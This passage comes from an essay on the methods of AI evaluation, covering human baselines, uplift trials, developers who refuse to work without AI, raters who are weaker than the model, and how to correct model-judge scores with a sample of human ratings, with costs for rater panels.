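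They published these results on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session. In the meantime, at least four models had taken the lead in Epoch AI's scores. The eight weeks of laboratory work alone took longer than the median time a model held the lead.

The internet-only group's results should stay current longer than the other group's because they show what novices can do without AI, which probably changes slowly. The other group's results apply to people using the models of mid-2025. A finding that those models gave little help also goes out of date faster than the opposite finding would have, because stronger successors might help novices even if the earlier models did not. If the earlier models had clearly helped, their successors probably would too.

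A later trial could save time by measuring partial progress. So few people finished the core tasks in the earlier trial that it could have detected only a large effect. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A trial with such steps as its main outcome might get a clear answer in fewer weeks. It could also compare a new AI group with the internet-only group from 2025, though differences between the recruits or laboratories could then look like an effect of AI. Adding a small new internet-only group would help reveal such differences, as anchor items do when a panel changes.

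#### Baselines that nobody measured

A human baseline can last longer because evaluators can compare many models with the same human times. But long tasks are expensive to measure. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks for its time-horizon estimates. It has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of these have measured human times, down from six. METR estimated the times for the other 26. These long tasks matter most for the newest models, which can already do most of the short ones.

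The choice of tasks and the time recorded for humans to complete them can affect a result as much as a new model does. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised the human completion times for 26 and changed its testing software. With these changes, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

Measuring the remaining 26 tasks would take a lot of work, but it is feasible. Kwa and colleagues found that often fewer than half of human attempts at long tasks succeed. If half succeed and METR wants three timed successes per task, it needs 156 attempts. At eight hours each, these take about 1,250 hours. By comparison, the biology trial scheduled nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time. Spread across the 14 models that METR re-estimated in January, the 1,250 hours come to about 90 per model.

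A human baseline loses its value once models can do nearly all the tasks. METR says its new set already has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a test Epoch AI developed with METR in which AI models work for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs. If a programmer needed two months to rebuild one of these programs, the median leader would have lost its place before the baseline was ready.

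Old models are also withdrawn, which is another reason to save their answers as anchors. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

### People who will not work without AI

To measure what people can do without AI, an evaluator needs people who are willing to work without it, and software developers have become less willing. Between February and June 2025, METR paid experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that a second study, begun in August 2025, had problems because more developers refused to take part or to submit certain tasks.

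The second study had 57 developers, ten of them from the first. For the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%. METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helps, because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

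Suppose that AI would save a developer 10% of the time on seven of ten tasks and 60% on the other three, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the study will find a saving of 10%. The study will also underestimate the saving if the developers who would gain the most from AI refuse to take part.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals, but rising expectations of AI seem to have mattered more, judging by its interviews. Those expectations may be wrong. Over the weeks of the biology trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Refusals therefore reflect how much people expect to gain from AI and don't measure how much they would actually gain.

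The direction of the bias is harder to predict for a human baseline. People who still accept work without AI may have kept their unaided skills in practice, making the baseline too strong, or they may have few better offers, making it too weak. Unaided skill may also decline across the profession, so baselines from 2024 and 2027 could differ even if both samples were perfectly representative.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but that might drive away more of the people who dislike working without it. A baseline project should at least record how many people refused and why. It could also offer some of those who refused much higher pay for a single short task, to see whether they perform differently from those who accepted.

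Some people will still take part in studies that may bar them from using AI. In the biology trial, 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and only four of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported occasionally using AI to study.

### Raters who are weaker than the model

When a new model is better at a task than the people judging it, the raters' mistakes can hide the improvement. Suppose one model answers 96% of questions correctly and its successor 98%, and raters judge each answer correctly 65% of the time. The raters will pass about 63.8% of the first model's answers and 64.4% of the second's. If the models answer different questions, the evaluator would need about 49,000 answers from each for a gap of that size to be statistically significant. With perfect raters, about 560 from each would be enough.

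The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose measuring the share of errors that a reviewer catches. An evaluator plants known errors in some outputs and counts how many the reviewer finds. The rate of errors that get through is then roughly

errors that remain = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a pilot at a global bank, people found that 3.2% of the sentences in one model's credit memos lacked support in the permitted sources, compared with 1.6% for a better model. If reviewers catch 70% of the first model's errors, 0.96% of its sentences will still be unsupported after review. If the better model's memos are so fluent that reviewers relax and catch only 40% of its errors, the same share will be unsupported.

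Nobody knows whether catch rates fall this far. Ali and colleagues suggest that the rate for fluent drafts with citations is below 70% and declines as drafts improve, but they offer this as a hypothesis and call the catch rate the least-studied quantity in the literature. They cite a field experiment in which consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks but were less accurate on work beyond the model's abilities. Those consultants were using the model rather than employed to check it. The many errors that expert reviewers missed in FrontierMath are more relevant evidence, though people made those errors, not a model.

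An evaluator can measure its own panel's catch rate by planting errors. With 50 planted errors, an observed rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, because a wrong drug name is easier to spot than a dose that is unsafe only for people with kidney disease.

#### What weaker raters can still judge

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. A rater who could not write a program can run it to see whether it works. A rater who could not write a legal memo can check that the cases it cites exist and contain the quoted words. These checks don't cover everything that matters, since a program can pass its tests and still be insecure, but raters can still do them however capable the model becomes.

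Raters can also observe results instead of judging advice. In the biology trial, assessors who did not know which group a participant was in checked outcomes such as whether a cell culture had stayed more than 85% viable through three rounds of growth. This evidence is strong but slow to collect, and evaluators cannot gather it when doing so would mean letting patients follow dangerous advice.

A third approach is to look for contradictions. If a chatbot recommends different doses when a rater asks the same question in two ways, at least one answer is probably wrong, and the rater doesn't need to know which. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

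Where none of these checks is possible, the evaluator needs stronger specialists or more time for each answer.

### Stretching human ratings with a model judge

Model judges can rate thousands of answers overnight. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of setting up a judge on persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make models misbehave. The simplest method, giving the judge a single rubric, worked best. In several cases it matched or beat a small pilot group of non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. More elaborate methods often added noise or fitted artificial practice data too closely. The simple method is useful when models change quickly because an evaluator can write a rubric faster than they can tune a complicated system. But the human graders were not experts, and Dev and colleagues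 urge test developers to check their judges against specialists.

Using a judge's scores directly would carry its biases into the result. Ali and colleagues recommend prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The judge scores all N outputs, and people also score a random sample of n of them. The estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(yᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(yᵢ) − h(yᵢ)]

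where f(yᵢ) is the judge's score for output i and h(yᵢ) is the human score. The first sum covers all the outputs and the second only the sample. The first term is the judge's average, and the second is how much the judge overrates the sampled outputs compared with people.

Suppose a judge passes 580 of 1,000 health answers. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge passes 60 and people pass 52. The judge's pass rate in the sample is 8 percentage points too high, so the estimated pass rate for all 1,000 answers is 58% − 8% = 50%. However bad the judge is, estimates from many such samples average out to the rate that people would have found by rating every answer, but a bad judge makes each estimate less precise.

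#### When the judge helps

The standard error is approximately

√(σ²_f / N + σ²_d / n)

where σ²_f is the variance of the judge's scores and σ²_d the variance of the differences between judge and people. With pass or fail scores and a pass rate near 50%, σ²_f is 0.25. If the judge is too generous as often as too strict, σ²_d is simply the share of outputs on which judge and people disagree.

With 100 human ratings and no judge, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100), or 5 percentage points. With a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time, it falls to √(0.25 / 1,000 + 0.10 / 100), or 3.5 points. But with a judge that agrees only 66% of the time, it is √(0.25 / 1,000 + 0.34 / 100), or 6 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. (The formula treats the two terms as independent. Because the 100 answers are among the 1,000, the exact errors are slightly smaller, at 3.4 and 5.8 points.)

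Tuned versions of the method avoid this loss by giving the judge less weight when it is unreliable:

tuned estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

This is the original estimate when λ is 1, and it ignores the judge when λ is 0. The evaluator chooses λ based on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. The next table uses the best value of λ in each row. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same 100 ratings, so the tuned figures are slightly optimistic.

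| Agreement between judge and people | People only | With judge, untuned | With judge, tuned |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 71% | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 66% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The two lower rows match GDPval's agreement rates between two experts and between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader. The comparison is rough because GDPval allowed ties. Without tuning, even a judge as good as another expert would make the estimate less precise. A model judge does not replace many experts on such difficult work.

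At 90% agreement, the judge is as useful as another 100 human ratings, since people alone would need 200 ratings to reach an error of 3.5 points. This saves about 17 hours of work for the health evaluator, and would save more than 100 hours in GDPval, where a comparison takes over an hour. Having the judge score more outputs adds little. Even if it scored an unlimited number, the untuned error would still be 3.2 points, because people have rated only 100 outputs.

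#### What the correction cannot fix

The sample has to be random. If people rate only the answers that look interesting, the correction will fit only those answers. The evaluator also needs a new sample for each model. Suppose the judge overrates the old chatbot by 8 points and the new one by 14, perhaps because of the new one's style. An evaluator who reuses the old correction will overstate the new chatbot's score by 6 points. Model judges therefore reduce the human work for each release but do not eliminate it.

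The correction also makes the result match the human ratings, including their mistakes. If people miss most of the unsafe doses in the sample, the final estimate of unsafe doses will be too low. The time saved is better spent on having specialists check the 100 answers slowly than on making the sample larger.

None of this works for open-ended investigation, which has no fixed list of outputs to sample. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote afterward that their AI agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An auditor can check a random sample of an agent's claims to estimate how many are false, but this does not show what the agent missed.

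### Standing panels, reserve lists and new recruits

An evaluator who expects a new model every seven weeks can prepare people in advance, either by paying a standing panel of raters to be available or by keeping a reserve list of people who have passed the screening and training but may decline any particular study. The alternative is to recruit a new panel for every release. The evaluator has to pay people under all three arrangements, whereas a conference does not have to pay its reviewers.

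An evaluator has to recruit more raters than a study needs, because some will be unavailable. The five-day health study needs 27 raters. If each member of a standing panel has a 90% chance of being free in a given week, the panel needs 33 members for the evaluator to be at least 95% sure of having 27. If the evaluator uses a reserve list whose members are each free only 60% of the time, the list needs about 55 people. Both figures assume that each person's availability is independent of the others', which isn't true in holiday periods or when a flu outbreak keeps clinicians at work.

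Suppose the evaluator runs seven five-day studies a year. Training costs $120 a person, and anyone already trained needs a one-hour refresher at $30 before each study. Members of the standing panel also receive $100 a month for keeping time free. These invented figures leave out the evaluator's own work and the $12,000 for ratings in each study, which is the same under all three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time before rating starts | Extra cost per year | Main threat to independence |
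|---|---|---:|---|
| Standing panel of 33 | About a day | $49,000 | Raters depend on repeated work and learn to recognise models |
| Reserve list of 55 | A few days | $12,000 | Whoever chooses from the list can favour lenient raters |
| New recruits each time | About four weeks | $23,000 | Haste, which may let unsuitable people through |

A reserve list is the cheapest option because the evaluator trains each person once and does not pay them between evaluations, but half the list may be on holiday when a model is released in August. A standing panel is worth its higher cost when the evaluator gets only a few days' notice, or when raters need security checks before they can see an unreleased model. Recruiting new raters each time is too slow for a five-day study, but it suits questions about ordinary users, because people who have rated chatbots seven times in a year no longer represent them.

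The evaluator should choose from the reserve list at random. If a developer could pick the 27 most lenient of the 55 people, the panel would be about 0.8 standard deviations more lenient than the list as a whole. If severity has a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale, this would raise the developer's score by 0.4 points. With random selection, most people also miss some studies, so they have less chance to learn a chatbot's style and depend less on the income.

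Specialists are harder to keep in reserve. An evaluator may find 55 clinicians, but there may be only a handful of virologists who can judge a particular laboratory protocol, and other evaluators will want them in the same week. Evaluators could share specialists through a common list with agreed screening, but if the people on the list share a mistaken view, every evaluation that uses it will have the same blind spot.

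These arrangements can also be used in sequence. On the day of a release, a model judge scores the new chatbot's answers, and six members of a standing panel check a random 100 of them, which takes each person about three hours. If the result differs clearly from the previous chatbot's, the evaluator calls in raters from the reserve list for the full study. The evaluator should decide how large a difference triggers the full study before seeing any scores. It should also run the full study after a few randomly chosen releases that fall below that threshold, because the quick check can miss a chatbot that has improved on average but become more dangerous on rare questions.
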